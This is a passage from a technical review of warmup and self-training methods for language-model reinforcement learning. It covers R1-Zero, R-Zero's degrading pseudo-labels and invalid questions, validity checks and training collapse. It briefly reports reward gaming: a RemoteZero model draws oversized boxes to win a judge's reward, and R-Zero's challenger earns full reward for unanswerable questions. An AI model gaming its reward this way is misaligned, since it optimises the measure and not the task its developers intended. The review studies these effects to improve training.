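| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 60.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 65.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 62.6% |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 58.9% |

Imitating the expert made every student better at customer service but worse at shopping, even though the expert was better than all of them at both tasks. The shopping models kept searching for more items until they ran out of turns. They had copied part of the expert's behaviour without learning when to stop and buy something.

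In the critique method, the expert reviews each action in the student's own attempts, explains any mistake, and gives the correct action. For example, if an agent cancelled a booking before checking the customer's identity, the expert would point out the missing check. The student then trains on the explanation and the corrected action, with its mistake still in the context.

Training on the critiques alone beat training on the corrected actions alone for every student and task, by 5 points on average. But the expert had the advantage of seeing information such as the reference actions. When it lacked that information, the students' customer-service success fell by 7.5 points on average.

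In a test on one model, the critique warmup was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the untrained model or imitation of the expert. Whether the same expert provided a useful warmup therefore depended on how the researchers used it.

### Why the results disagree

A lack of early successes explains little of the disagreement between these results. R1-Zero, the agents and the InftyThink+ run without a warmup could all solve some problems before training, and Qwen2.5-VL could earn partial credit. The minimum ability that STaR needed matters more for weaker models and harder tasks. Most of the models here could already start learning, so the open question is whether a warmup gives them any further benefit.

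An unfamiliar format is a stronger reason for a warmup. Agentic-DPO scored zero without one because its parser rejected every output. R1-Zero's tags were much easier to learn, since the prompt described them and the model earned a reward for using them. InftyThink+'s summaries seem more likely to need examples, although the experiment on ordinary reasoning can't confirm this.

The source of the data may explain some of the less successful warmups. Gemini's examples gave no lasting advantage on the image tasks, and imitating an expert's actions gave the agents none on new tasks. The critiques worked better, perhaps because they addressed the student's own mistakes. R1's warmup data came from R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. But outside data is not always a problem, since Claude wrote the Countdown examples that helped Llama, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the search examples that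 improved a small Qwen model.

Which model appears better can depend on the length of the run. If the image experiment had stopped after 200 steps, the model with a warmup would have appeared better. Halfway through the InftyThink+ run, the model without a warmup was still improving.

Stability matters as well, and Zheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account of it. The reward applies to a whole answer, but the usual algorithms update the model token by token. This is a good approximation only if the model in training gives each token nearly the same probability as the model that wrote it. For each token, the ratio of the two probabilities is

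π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old).

Here μ_old is the token's probability in the software that generated the answer, π_old is the token's probability under the same model in the training software, and π_new is its probability after further updates. The first factor differs from 1 because the two programs calculate it slightly differently, and the second because the weights have changed since the model wrote the answer.

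If each token's ratio is 1 + δ, the ratio for the whole answer is the product of the token ratios. Token-by-token training in effect replaces this product with 1 plus the sum of the δ values. If δ is 0.0001 for every token, the product for a 1,000-token answer is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. For a 10,000-token answer, they are 2.72 and 2. Real errors partly cancel, but the example shows why long reasoning is sensitive to tiny mismatches.

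Zheng and colleagues kept training stable by correcting for the mismatch. When they reused a batch for several updates, they also limited large changes. Their model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, so they made it use the same subnetworks in training as when it wrote the answer. Once training was stable, long runs with different cold starts reached comparable final performance. They recommend focusing more on reinforcement learning itself than on the details of the cold start.

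That advice fits other studies in which the head start from warmup faded, but it may not hold everywhere. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on health questions, the same Llama model ended with a much lower score after one warmup than after another, even though reinforcement learning followed both. More training might have closed that gap, or one warmup might have caused lasting damage. Zheng and colleagues' result is also about which warmup to choose, so it doesn't show whether a model with no warmup would have caught up.

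### The case for a warmup

A warmup is most clearly useful when the model can't produce any output the check accepts, or when developers want something the reward doesn't measure. DeepSeek could have trained R1-Zero for longer without making its reasoning easier to read, because nothing in the reward favoured clear writing. Warmup examples can demonstrate a style directly, although the language tests suggest that later rewards have to maintain it.

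Warmups can also save a lot of computation when good examples already exist. R1-Zero began to use "wait" frequently only after 8,000 steps, while Gandhi and colleagues used 1,000 examples to teach a small Llama model to backtrack and verify its work. Even if both approaches can reach the same accuracy, a developer with a limited budget may never reach it without a warmup.

The InftyThink+ collapse is another reason to use a warmup, but it is probably too early to generalise from it, because R1-Zero trained for ten times as many steps without a warmup and ended near its best accuracy.

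### The case for going without

R1-Zero shows that a capable base model with a reliable way to check its answers can learn advanced reasoning without a warmup. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. People often leave their checks and false starts out of written solutions, so a model that imitates those solutions may learn to skip these steps too.

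A warmup can restrict exploration even when every example is correct. Suppose a model uses an unusual but effective method in 5% of its attempts. In 16 attempts at a question, it has a 56% chance of using that method at least once. If a warmup on more conventional solutions cuts that rate from 5% to 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%. Reinforcement learning can only reward the method when the model tries it, so a small loss of variety at the start could have a large effect later.

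The direct evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Zhang and colleagues measured reward but not the variety of the model's attempts. R1-Zero's 9.3-point lead over R1 on CNMO fits the argument, but differences in the two models' rewards and later training could also explain it. Kumar and colleagues found that imitation made a model's second answers less varied, while RRV and colleagues' warmup on many different approaches had the opposite effect. Narrow examples therefore risk restricting the model, and developers may be able to avoid this by choosing more varied ones.

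DeepSeek's objection to human-written solutions also applies less to the cold-start data it used to warm up R1. R1-Zero had already learned to check its work without a warmup, and the cold-start examples kept that habit while making the reasoning easier to read.

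## R-Zero: questions and labels that get worse over the rounds

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a warmup, using questions with known answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also skips the warmup, but gives the model no questions or answers. One copy of the model writes mathematics problems, another solves them, and a majority vote among the solver's attempts supplies the label.

R-Zero's training loop improves the model for a few rounds and then makes it worse. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on mathematics tests rose by 6.49 points over three rounds and fell in the fourth. Later studies found that both the questions and the labels get worse over the rounds.

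### How the loop works

Huang and colleagues call the two copies the Challenger and the Solver. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then trains the Challenger to write questions that split the Solver's answers.
2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver answers each of these ten times.
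3. A filter keeps a question if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
4. GRPO trains the Solver on the remaining questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

The Challenger's reward for a question is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − (the share of the batch with similar wording),

with a minimum of zero. Here p̂ is the share of the Solver's answers that match the pseudo-label, so the reward is highest when exactly half of them do. The reasoning resembles Cen and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, in which a question teaches most when the model gets it right half the time. But p̂ measures how often the Solver agrees with itself, which is the same as accuracy only if the most common answer is right.

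Keeping the two copies separate helps. When one model played both roles, 63.4% of the first round's labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for separate copies. The single model's mathematics score also fell from the second round onwards. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### When the vote picks the wrong answer

In an invented example, the Challenger asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. A solver that forgets to subtract the overlap gets 41, and one that subtracts the multiples of 24 instead of 12 gets 37.

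| Answer | Attempts out of ten | Advantage in training | Attempts out of ten, a few rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (wrong) | 5 | +1 | 9 |
| 33 (right) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 37 (wrong) | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The vote selects 41 as the label. Since exactly half the answers are 41, the Challenger gets the highest possible reward and the filter keeps the question. If the Solver's answers split the same way during training, GRPO makes 41 more likely and penalizes the correct answer as strongly as the other wrong one.

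A few rounds later, nine of the ten attempts give 41, and the filter discards similar questions as too easy. Without an outside check, the filter can't distinguish a mistake the Solver now makes consistently from a skill it has mastered.

The filter also keeps the questions on which the vote is least certain. Votes of eight or more out of ten are probably more reliable, but the Solver has less to learn from those questions. Very low agreement often means that a question is faulty, so the filter also removes some bad data. Removing the filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.07 to 47.35.

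### Rise and fall over fifteen rounds

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and then fell by 14 points. At several checkpoints, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems.

| | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 41.6% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
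| Pass@8 | 73.8% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| Distinct correct solutions per problem | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

Pass@8 fell along with pass@1, so the model lost both variety and reliability rather than trading one for the other. From round 4 to round 15, the number of correct solutions fell by about a third, and the number of distinct correct solutions fell by almost half.

A second group, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), saw much the same pattern in *Questioning the Questions*. They ran R-Zero for ten rounds on the same base model, which scored 46.17 on seven mathematics tests before training. The score peaked at 49.10 in round three and ended at 34.60.

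### Questions with no right answer

Li and colleagues sampled 200 of the Challenger's questions from each of the first five rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they were valid. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The most common faults were contradictions, problems with no solution, ambiguity and missing information.

R-Zero's reward can encourage such questions. Suppose the Challenger asks for the area of a triangle but gives only two sides, 5 and 7, which aren't enough to determine it. Half of the Solver's attempts might assume a right angle between the two sides and answer 17.5, while the rest make other assumptions. The vote then splits in half, as it would on a good question of the right difficulty, and the Challenger gets full reward.

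The filter has the same weakness. In round five, 39.5% of the questions were valid before filtering and 27.6% were valid after it, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second. The model's final score was 49.91 with the repaired set and 46.54 with the original set, which was almost the same as its score before training.

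GPT-5.6-Sol's repairs were meant to keep the difficulty the same, but they may have improved the questions in other ways. The 3.4-point gap is also about as large as the variation between seeds that *Phantom Gains* found in majority-vote training, although an average over seven tests should vary less. Invalid questions probably cause part of R-Zero's decline, and repeating this experiment several times would show more clearly how much.

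The questions also become repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the Solver's training questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero penalises similar wording, but the Challenger can generate the same type of question in different words. In round five, the wording measure split the largest type into 22 clusters. For a type that fills 30% of a batch, the penalty is 0.30 if the measure puts the type in one cluster and about 0.014 if it splits the type evenly into 22.

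### Label accuracy by round

The labels get worse too. Huang and colleagues graded samples of R-Zero's labels against answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, against answers from Gemini. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same for a related loop in *AERO*, using DeepSeek-R1's answers as the reference.

In AERO, a single model writes the questions, solves them and checks the solutions. To check a question, the model solves it two more times, each time after being told that one of its two most common answers is wrong. If both attempts give the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the solver doesn't train on that question.

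| Correct labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero's vote, graded with GPT-4o | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | – | – |
| R-Zero's vote, graded with Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | – |
| Majority vote on AERO's questions | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| AERO's own check | 72.3% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 50.9% |

Both R-Zero rows trend downward, but they differ by up to 14 points in the same round, so the exact figures depend heavily on the grader. From round two onwards, AERO's check was much more accurate than a vote, although part of its lead could come from skipping questions on which the two new solutions disagreed.

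Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions, and R-Zero's results partly support this. Its round-one Solver correctly answered 59% of the questions from round one but only 47% of those from round three. That 12-point drop is most of the 16-point fall in label accuracy measured using GPT-4o over the same rounds.

But an invalid question can look like a hard one. If a problem has no right answer, the Solver's answer will often differ from the reference model's, and this counts as a Solver error. Some of the apparent rise in difficulty may therefore be a rise in invalid questions.

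A model's scores can rise even as its training labels become less accurate. AERO's models improved on most tests through round five, even though only about half of the final labels were correct. Better labels still helped. Replacing AERO's check with a majority vote lowered the best average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.5 to 46.9.

### The same decline with images

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts R-Zero to questions about images. In its system, Marvo, the challenger writes a multiple-choice question about an image and supplies the answer itself. The challenger's reward is the solver's accuracy with image tools minus its accuracy without them, which favours questions that need the tools.

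Another model judged 68.5% of the first round's question-and-answer pairs to be correct. The figure stayed above 60% through round four, dropped to 58.7% in round five and ended at 43.6% in round eight. Scores on most of the four benchmarks peaked in round five or six. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, accuracy fell from 78.5% in round six to 72.3% in round seven. Accuracy on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, instead stayed between 62% and 64%.

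Marvo's main runs began with a supervised warmup because the untrained models struggled to use the Python tool. The eight-round run apparently did too, so the warmup didn't prevent the later decline. Yang and colleagues skipped the warmup for a simpler zoom tool, and accuracy on V* still rose from 84.3% to 91.1%. The warmup seems to have taught the model to use an unfamiliar tool, but it didn't address the quality of later questions.

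### Are wrong labels the main cause?

Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero collapses because training only on self-made data causes a general loss of variety. They think wrong labels are not the main cause. Label accuracy in each round was similar for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, yet the smallest model started to decline after round one, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest kept improving until round three, when about 49% were correct.

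The comparison shows that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline. Wrong labels may still do harm, since a smaller model may tolerate fewer of them. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that falling label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training. But self-training loops can decline even when a reliable check supplies the labels, so better labels alone may not be enough.

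The larger model's better start delayed the decline by two rounds but didn't prevent it. A warmup that only makes the Solver better at mathematics might likewise delay it by a few rounds.

### A warmup for spotting bad questions

Li and colleagues use a warmup for a different purpose in their system, R-Quest, which first teaches the Solver to recognise invalid questions. They had GPT-5.6-Sol label questions from five rounds of R-Zero, producing a training set of 802 valid questions with answers and 1,141 invalid ones. They then trained the Solver for 15 steps of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving a valid question or rejecting an invalid one, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid one.

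This warmup depends on an earlier run without warmup, just as R1's cold-start data came from R1-Zero. The warmup raised the model's mathematics score only slightly, from 46.17 to 47.07.

The new skill becomes useful in the rounds that follow. The Solver judges each new question nine times, and if most of the judgements are "invalid", the Challenger loses reward and the question is dropped from training. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any is the same exercise in different words. If a share p of the batch is of the same type, a question passes with probability of about

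(1 − p)⁸,

which is 43% when p is 10% and only 6% when p is 30%.

With these changes, the score reached 51.92 in round ten, 17 points above R-Zero's score in that round. The share of valid questions was 88.0% in round one and between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four onwards.

In the ablations, the validity feedback mattered most for lasting improvement. Removing that feedback made the score collapse in the later rounds, whereas removing the comparison between questions caused a milder decline that left the score above the base model's. A stricter comparison of each question with 16 others produced more variety but lower scores, perhaps because it also rejected harder versions of familiar exercises.

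The effect of the warmup by itself is less clear. In every round of R-Quest, warmup examples make up 10% of the Solver's data, and the Solver keeps getting better at judging questions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, rose from 64.8% after the warmup to 72.9% in round ten. When Li and colleagues froze the judge instead, the best mathematics score was 49.93, slightly below the 50.27 of the version without validity feedback, though the frozen judge did better on programming and general reasoning. A short warmup apparently gives the loop a usable check, but the check needs further training to help much in mathematics.

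AERO contains something like a warmup for the question writer. Its first round trains the model only to write questions of suitable difficulty, and each later round combines new question-writing data with the previous round's solutions. When the model instead trained all its skills on the current round's data from the start, its mathematics scores eventually fell below the base model's. Gao and colleagues changed the whole schedule in this comparison, so the result doesn't isolate the first round's effect.

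In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model sets itself coding tasks, and running the code verifies both the tasks and the answers, so no voting is needed. Most questions in ordinary language can't be verified this way.

### Signals that come before the peak

If a decline is likely, developers can at least try to stop training before it starts. Wang and colleagues found that four common measures, including the variety of the wording and the spread of the rewards, fluctuated but gave no useful warning. They proposed measuring how much new material each round contains.

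After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then calculate how surprising the next round's text is to this small model, where surprise is the average of −log(probability) per token, and subtract the surprise of the text it was trained on. If the small model fits the previous round exactly, the difference is

C = KL(p_new ‖ p_old) + H(p_new) − H(p_old),

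where p_old and p_new are the distributions of text in the two rounds and H is entropy, a measure of variety.

C is 0 when a round exactly repeats the previous one, but it can also be 0 when variety collapses. Suppose the old round is evenly divided among four types of question and the new one contains only one of them. The KL term is log 4, but entropy falls by log 4, so they cancel. A low value can therefore be a sign of either repetition or narrowing.

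In the 15-round run, C reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods, C fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds of low C raised the six methods' average accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, within 0.83 points of the accuracy from using the test answers to choose the best checkpoint.

The measure does not assess correctness, so a round full of novel but contradictory questions could score well. It would therefore supplement a validity check. It also cannot restart a loop that has run out of useful material. For that, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong, which raised the average mathematics score of their full method from 53.55 to 55.67.

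### Fresh questions from outside the loop

Even unlabelled material can help. *RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find the region of an aerial image that suits a request, such as the best place to resettle people after an earthquake. The model draws a box, and its reward depends on a judge's assessment of how well the part of the image inside the box fits the request. The requests come from an existing dataset, so they can't deteriorate as R-Zero's questions do.

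RemoteZero's first stage uses an outside model as the judge, which raised test accuracy from 48.1% to 65.1%. In each later round, a frozen copy of the previous round's model was the judge, and accuracy reached 71.3%. Yao and colleagues report that performance improved consistently over these rounds and kept improving as the pool of unlabelled data grew.

The first stage works as a warmup, but it didn't need a much stronger teacher. It led to 65.1% with a 72-billion-parameter judge and 64.2% with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model as judge. Judging a box was easier for this model than drawing one, so it could learn from its own judgements.

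But the model could get a higher reward from the judge by drawing boxes that were too big, because a larger box is more likely to contain the right place. Without a penalty for size, final accuracy was 65.9%. Even with the penalty, the boxes fitted their targets less precisely than those of a model trained on human labels.

### Easy labelled problems first

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyRL, which does begin with a warmup on labelled data. It uses 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains with GRPO on the easy problems. In each later round, it labels some of the harder problems itself and trains on them together with the easy ones.

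Its rule for accepting labels is almost the opposite of R-Zero's. If all the model's attempts at a problem agree, their answer becomes the label. If they nearly agree, which by default means the entropy of the answers is at most 0.3, the model reviews the competing answers and chooses one. All other problems wait for a later round. With ten attempts, even a nine-to-one split has an entropy of about 0.33, so that problem would have to wait.

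Yu and colleagues report that the quality of the pseudo-labels improved steadily over the rounds, even as the selected problems became harder. With EasyRL, the average mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 32.6 before training to 37.1, 38.6 and 40.3 over three rounds. An unsupervised method that did not use the labelled problems reached 38.5, which is higher than EasyRL's score after one round but lower than its score after three.

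These scores don't separate the effect of the warmup from the rest of the design. The easy problems stay in the training data throughout, the harder ones come from an existing collection, and the selection rule avoids close votes. Any of these could keep the labels from getting worse. R-Zero also peaks at about three rounds, so a longer run would better test whether EasyRL avoids the decline.

R-Zero reports an experiment in which the model went through the self-training rounds first and was then trained with GRPO on human-labelled mathematics problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone. Mixing the labelled problems into the self-training rounds helped less than using them afterwards. The self-training rounds served as the warmup here, and they helped because they stopped before their labels had done the model much harm.

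## Loops with a reliable check that still stall or collapse

R-Zero's decline came partly from wrong pseudo-labels and faulty questions. Known answers and test suites remove most of those errors, but loops that use them can still stop improving, lose variety or collapse. Some experiments below use a weaker check or none, which helps separate the failures a reliable check prevents from those it doesn't.

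### When filtering no longer improves the data

A round can only help if the answers it keeps are better than the answers the model usually gives. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is average accuracy. f's answers after filtering by g are written f[w(g)]. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a question about babysitting pay five times and gets it right three times, for an accuracy of 60%. The checker accepts three answers, two of which are right, for an accuracy of 66.7%. The gap between the two accuracies is 6.7 points. If training reproduces the filtered answers with an error of at most ε, accuracy rises by at least the gap minus ε.

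Song and colleagues measured this gap in loops using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model checked its own answers, so the check was not fully reliable. The gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds on grade-school word problems and within four on competition mathematics.

This can happen quickly. Suppose, for example, that 60% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain obvious mistakes and 20% contain subtle ones. The judge rejects every obvious mistake but accepts 90% of both the right answers and the subtle mistakes. After filtering, 75% of the answers are right, so the gap is 15 points. Once the model has learned to write answers like the accepted ones, only subtle mistakes remain. The judge accepts these as often as right answers, so the gap is zero after one round.

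Even with a perfect check, a loop stalls when the model either always or never solves each question. If the model solves a question with probability p, its accepted answers are all right, so they are more accurate than its unfiltered answers by 1 − p. This gap is zero for a question the model always solves, and the filter keeps nothing for a question it never solves. A model that always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40 therefore has nothing left to learn from filtering. A model that solves every question 60% of the time has the same accuracy but a gap of 40 points on each one.

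Some tasks leave little room for improvement from the start. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for Qwen-2 models of every size, probably because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

A more accurate starting model would probably not have kept these loops going much longer. The gap closed at a similar rate in all the Qwen-1.5 models, although their accuracy on the word problems before training ranged from 53% to 75%. Higher accuracy also didn't guarantee a larger initial gap. The 14-billion-parameter model was 11 points more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its initial gap was 1.8 points, compared with 4.1 for the smaller model.

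Improving the judge looks more promising. The gap was 2.0 points when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model scored its own answers and 5.3 points when the 72-billion-parameter model scored them. A warmup that teaches judging, like the one in R-Quest, could therefore delay a stall when the model checks itself. When the answers are known, a warmup would instead have to make some of the unsolved questions solvable.

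A warmup could also have provided part of the first round's improvement. Two of the models improved by more than the gap could explain, and Song and colleagues found that these models had simply learned to put their answers in the required format.

### Easy questions take over the data

Even when the correct answers are known, most of a round's training data can come from questions that are already easy for the model. Zhong and colleagues sorted medical questions into four equal groups by how often their warmed-up models solved them. Most of the accepted solutions came from the easier groups and few from the hardest.

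They compared three loops, all starting with the same warmup on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. STaR generated one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, and kept the answer if it was correct. ReST-EM, a later variant, sampled ten answers per question and kept all the correct ones. HSIR, their own method, also recovered solutions to hard questions and removed repetitive ones. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the medical test.

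| Loop | After the warmup | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.1% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| ReST-EM | 38.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| HSIR | 38.1% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 46.6% |

When the researchers extended the runs to five rounds, STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, while HSIR kept improving, but by less each round. They suspect that STaR and ReST-EM overfitted to easy questions. Every round restarted from the original model, so unless the decline was chance, it must have come from the training data. With 1,273 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the five-round comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

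HSIR recovers solutions to hard questions from the model's failures:

1. It searches a wrong solution for a step that states the right answer.
2. It deletes everything after that step and inserts a marker that ends the reasoning.
3. The model then gives its final answer five times, and the filter keeps the right ones.

HSIR could use at least one failed solution this way for nearly 70% of the questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. The extra sampling took about a quarter of the time needed to generate full solutions.

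The recovered reasoning is not always sound, though. In one published example, where the correct option was D, the model wrote "then perhaps the answer is D" while wavering, then settled on C. HSIR cut the solution off at D and counted it as correct. On a four-option test, a long solution that considers every option will often mention the right one, so some of the recovered solutions are probably lucky guesses.

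The recovered solutions still seem useful for training. After one round, ReST-EM scored 41.6%. Recovering solutions alone raised this to 44.5%, while removing repetitive solutions alone raised it to 42.7%. On grade-school mathematics, removing repetitive solutions helped slightly more than recovering solutions did.

A larger warmup raised the scores but did not solve the imbalance. When the warmup used all 9,300 solutions instead of 1,000, the model started at 46.6%. One round of ReST-EM then added only 0.6 points, while one round of HSIR, which looks for solutions to hard questions, added 4.3. Zhong and colleagues did not continue these runs, so the results don't show whether the larger warmup would have prevented the later decline.

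### A rise to 81%, then a fall to almost nothing

Collapse can be much more abrupt in reinforcement learning. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used REINFORCE to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on competitive programming problems. A program earned 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer with others sampled for the same problem.

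In one run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The type of problem and the reward stayed the same. Lin thinks training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model to brittle patterns that had happened to earn rewards. This is plausible, but Lin did not track the variety of the programs, so the experiment doesn't confirm it.

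Penalising the model for moving too far from a reference model, a common precaution meant to preserve its general abilities, did not help in a set of shorter runs. The pass rate ended at 6% after 50 steps without the penalty and 7% with it. With a penalty that increased over time, it ended at 0%. When training continued from those damaged models, the penalised runs did worse than the run without a penalty. Lin suggests that the penalty held each model close to the damaged version it had started from.

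The 200-step run used only one seed, so Lin also trained chains of ten 20-step stages with several seeds. In the simplest chain, each stage continued from the last checkpoint of the previous stage. With early stopping, each stage instead started from the previous stage's best checkpoint and ended about three steps after the step number at which the previous stage had peaked. Lin also tried replacing REINFORCE with GRPO.

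| Training | Number of chains | Final pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% |

Early stopping nearly doubled REINFORCE's average, but it did not reliably prevent collapse. When Lin combined it with GRPO, two of the three chains finished 3 to 4 points above GRPO alone with the same seeds. The third reached 64.8% in stage seven and was above 30% after stage nine, then fell to zero in stage ten.

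Switching from REINFORCE to GRPO did not stop the pass rate from falling within a stage either. It dropped by an average of 16.5 points from its peak to the last step under GRPO, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE. GRPO finished higher mainly because more of the improvement carried over from one stage to the next. GRPO also helped less on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, where the final pass rate was 4.9% with REINFORCE, 6.8% with GRPO and 8.2% with REINFORCE and early stopping.

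Some of the measured drop within stages may be noise. The highest of 20 noisy readings is usually well above the last one, even if the model hasn't changed. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected difference is about 1.9 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 9 points would produce an average drop of about 17 points. Noise can't explain why the long run fell to nearly zero and stayed there, but it makes the 20-step stages weaker evidence of repeated collapse.

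None of these methods clearly improved on the untrained model. In another of Lin's tests, that model scored 25.0%, higher than every average in the table. If the two tests are comparable, early stopping and GRPO mostly limited the drop in score.

Lin directly tested different starting points. A new 20-step stage rose from 63% to 81% when it started from the long run's 50-step checkpoint, but fell from 41% to zero when it started from the 150-step checkpoint. A better start can therefore make a large difference over the next few steps. But in the chains with early stopping, every stage started from the best checkpoint available, and one chain still collapsed.

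The first score was also a poor guide to the model's condition. The 150-step checkpoint started at 41% and the 100-step checkpoint at 31%, yet the 100-step checkpoint recovered to 77%. A model that scores well right after a warmup might likewise be close to collapse.

The Qwen models had already learned to follow instructions, and the larger one could solve about a quarter of the problems, so scarce rewards and an unfamiliar format probably did not cause the collapse. Lin did not test an additional warmup. The earlier InftyThink+ experiment, in which a warmup seemed to prevent a collapse, suggests that one might help in some cases, but there is little evidence for a general effect.

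### Higher scores, less variety

A loop can lose variety while its main score is still rising. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three open models for up to five rounds on questions with known answers. They compared supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and a method that alternated between the two. Accuracy generally improved before levelling off or dipping slightly after four or five rounds. With the alternating method, Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 61.8% to 72.8%.

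To measure variety, they sampled 50 answers per question from Mistral-7B and compared their wording and meaning. For word problems, they also counted the different equations used. Variety fell under all three training methods, among both right and wrong answers.

Even a perfect check can't prevent a model's correct answers from becoming less varied, because it accepts them all equally. Suppose a model uses two correct methods equally often, and each round trains it to match the mix of methods in eight accepted answers. By chance, one method will usually appear more often than the other, and the next round starts from that uneven mix. The chance that two answers use different methods shrinks by an eighth per round on average, from 50% at the start to about 13% after ten rounds. Larger samples slow this loss but don't stop it.

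Reinforcement learning can also favour the more common method directly. In a simple model where each possible answer i has its own adjustable score, the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to

pᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where pᵢ is the probability of the answer, rᵢ is its reward and J is the average reward. If one correct answer has a probability of 40% and another has 10%, the first gets four times as large a push. It therefore becomes even more dominant, although both answers earn the same reward.

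Song and colleagues found no loss of variety when they used known answers instead of the model's own judgements, which seems to conflict with this result. But they measured pass@k, which can stay the same even if a model that could solve a problem in three ways can now solve it in only one. With imperfect checks, pass@k at large k did fall, even when the judge was a much larger model. A reliable check may therefore preserve the range of questions a model can solve without preserving the range of methods it uses.

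Wu and colleagues also argue that the loops taught the models few new abilities. They took the questions that later models got right and the first-round model got wrong, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. This is weak evidence for the five-option questions, since random guessing would almost certainly succeed within 64 attempts. The results on mathematics and programming are better evidence that the later rounds mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

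### Losses on unfamiliar tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on grade-school word problems carried over to competition algebra. Algebra accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with preference optimisation. The rise came mainly from easier problems, and they conclude that the model improved on these at the expense of harder ones.

Their measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. It is the difference between accuracy on the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy on the easiest level rises from 40% to 50% and accuracy on the hardest stays at 10%, the measure rises from 0.75 to 0.80, even though the model has gotten no worse at the hardest problems.

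Zhong and colleagues report a clearer loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, using preference optimisation and known answers, and tested it on mathematics and medicine.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
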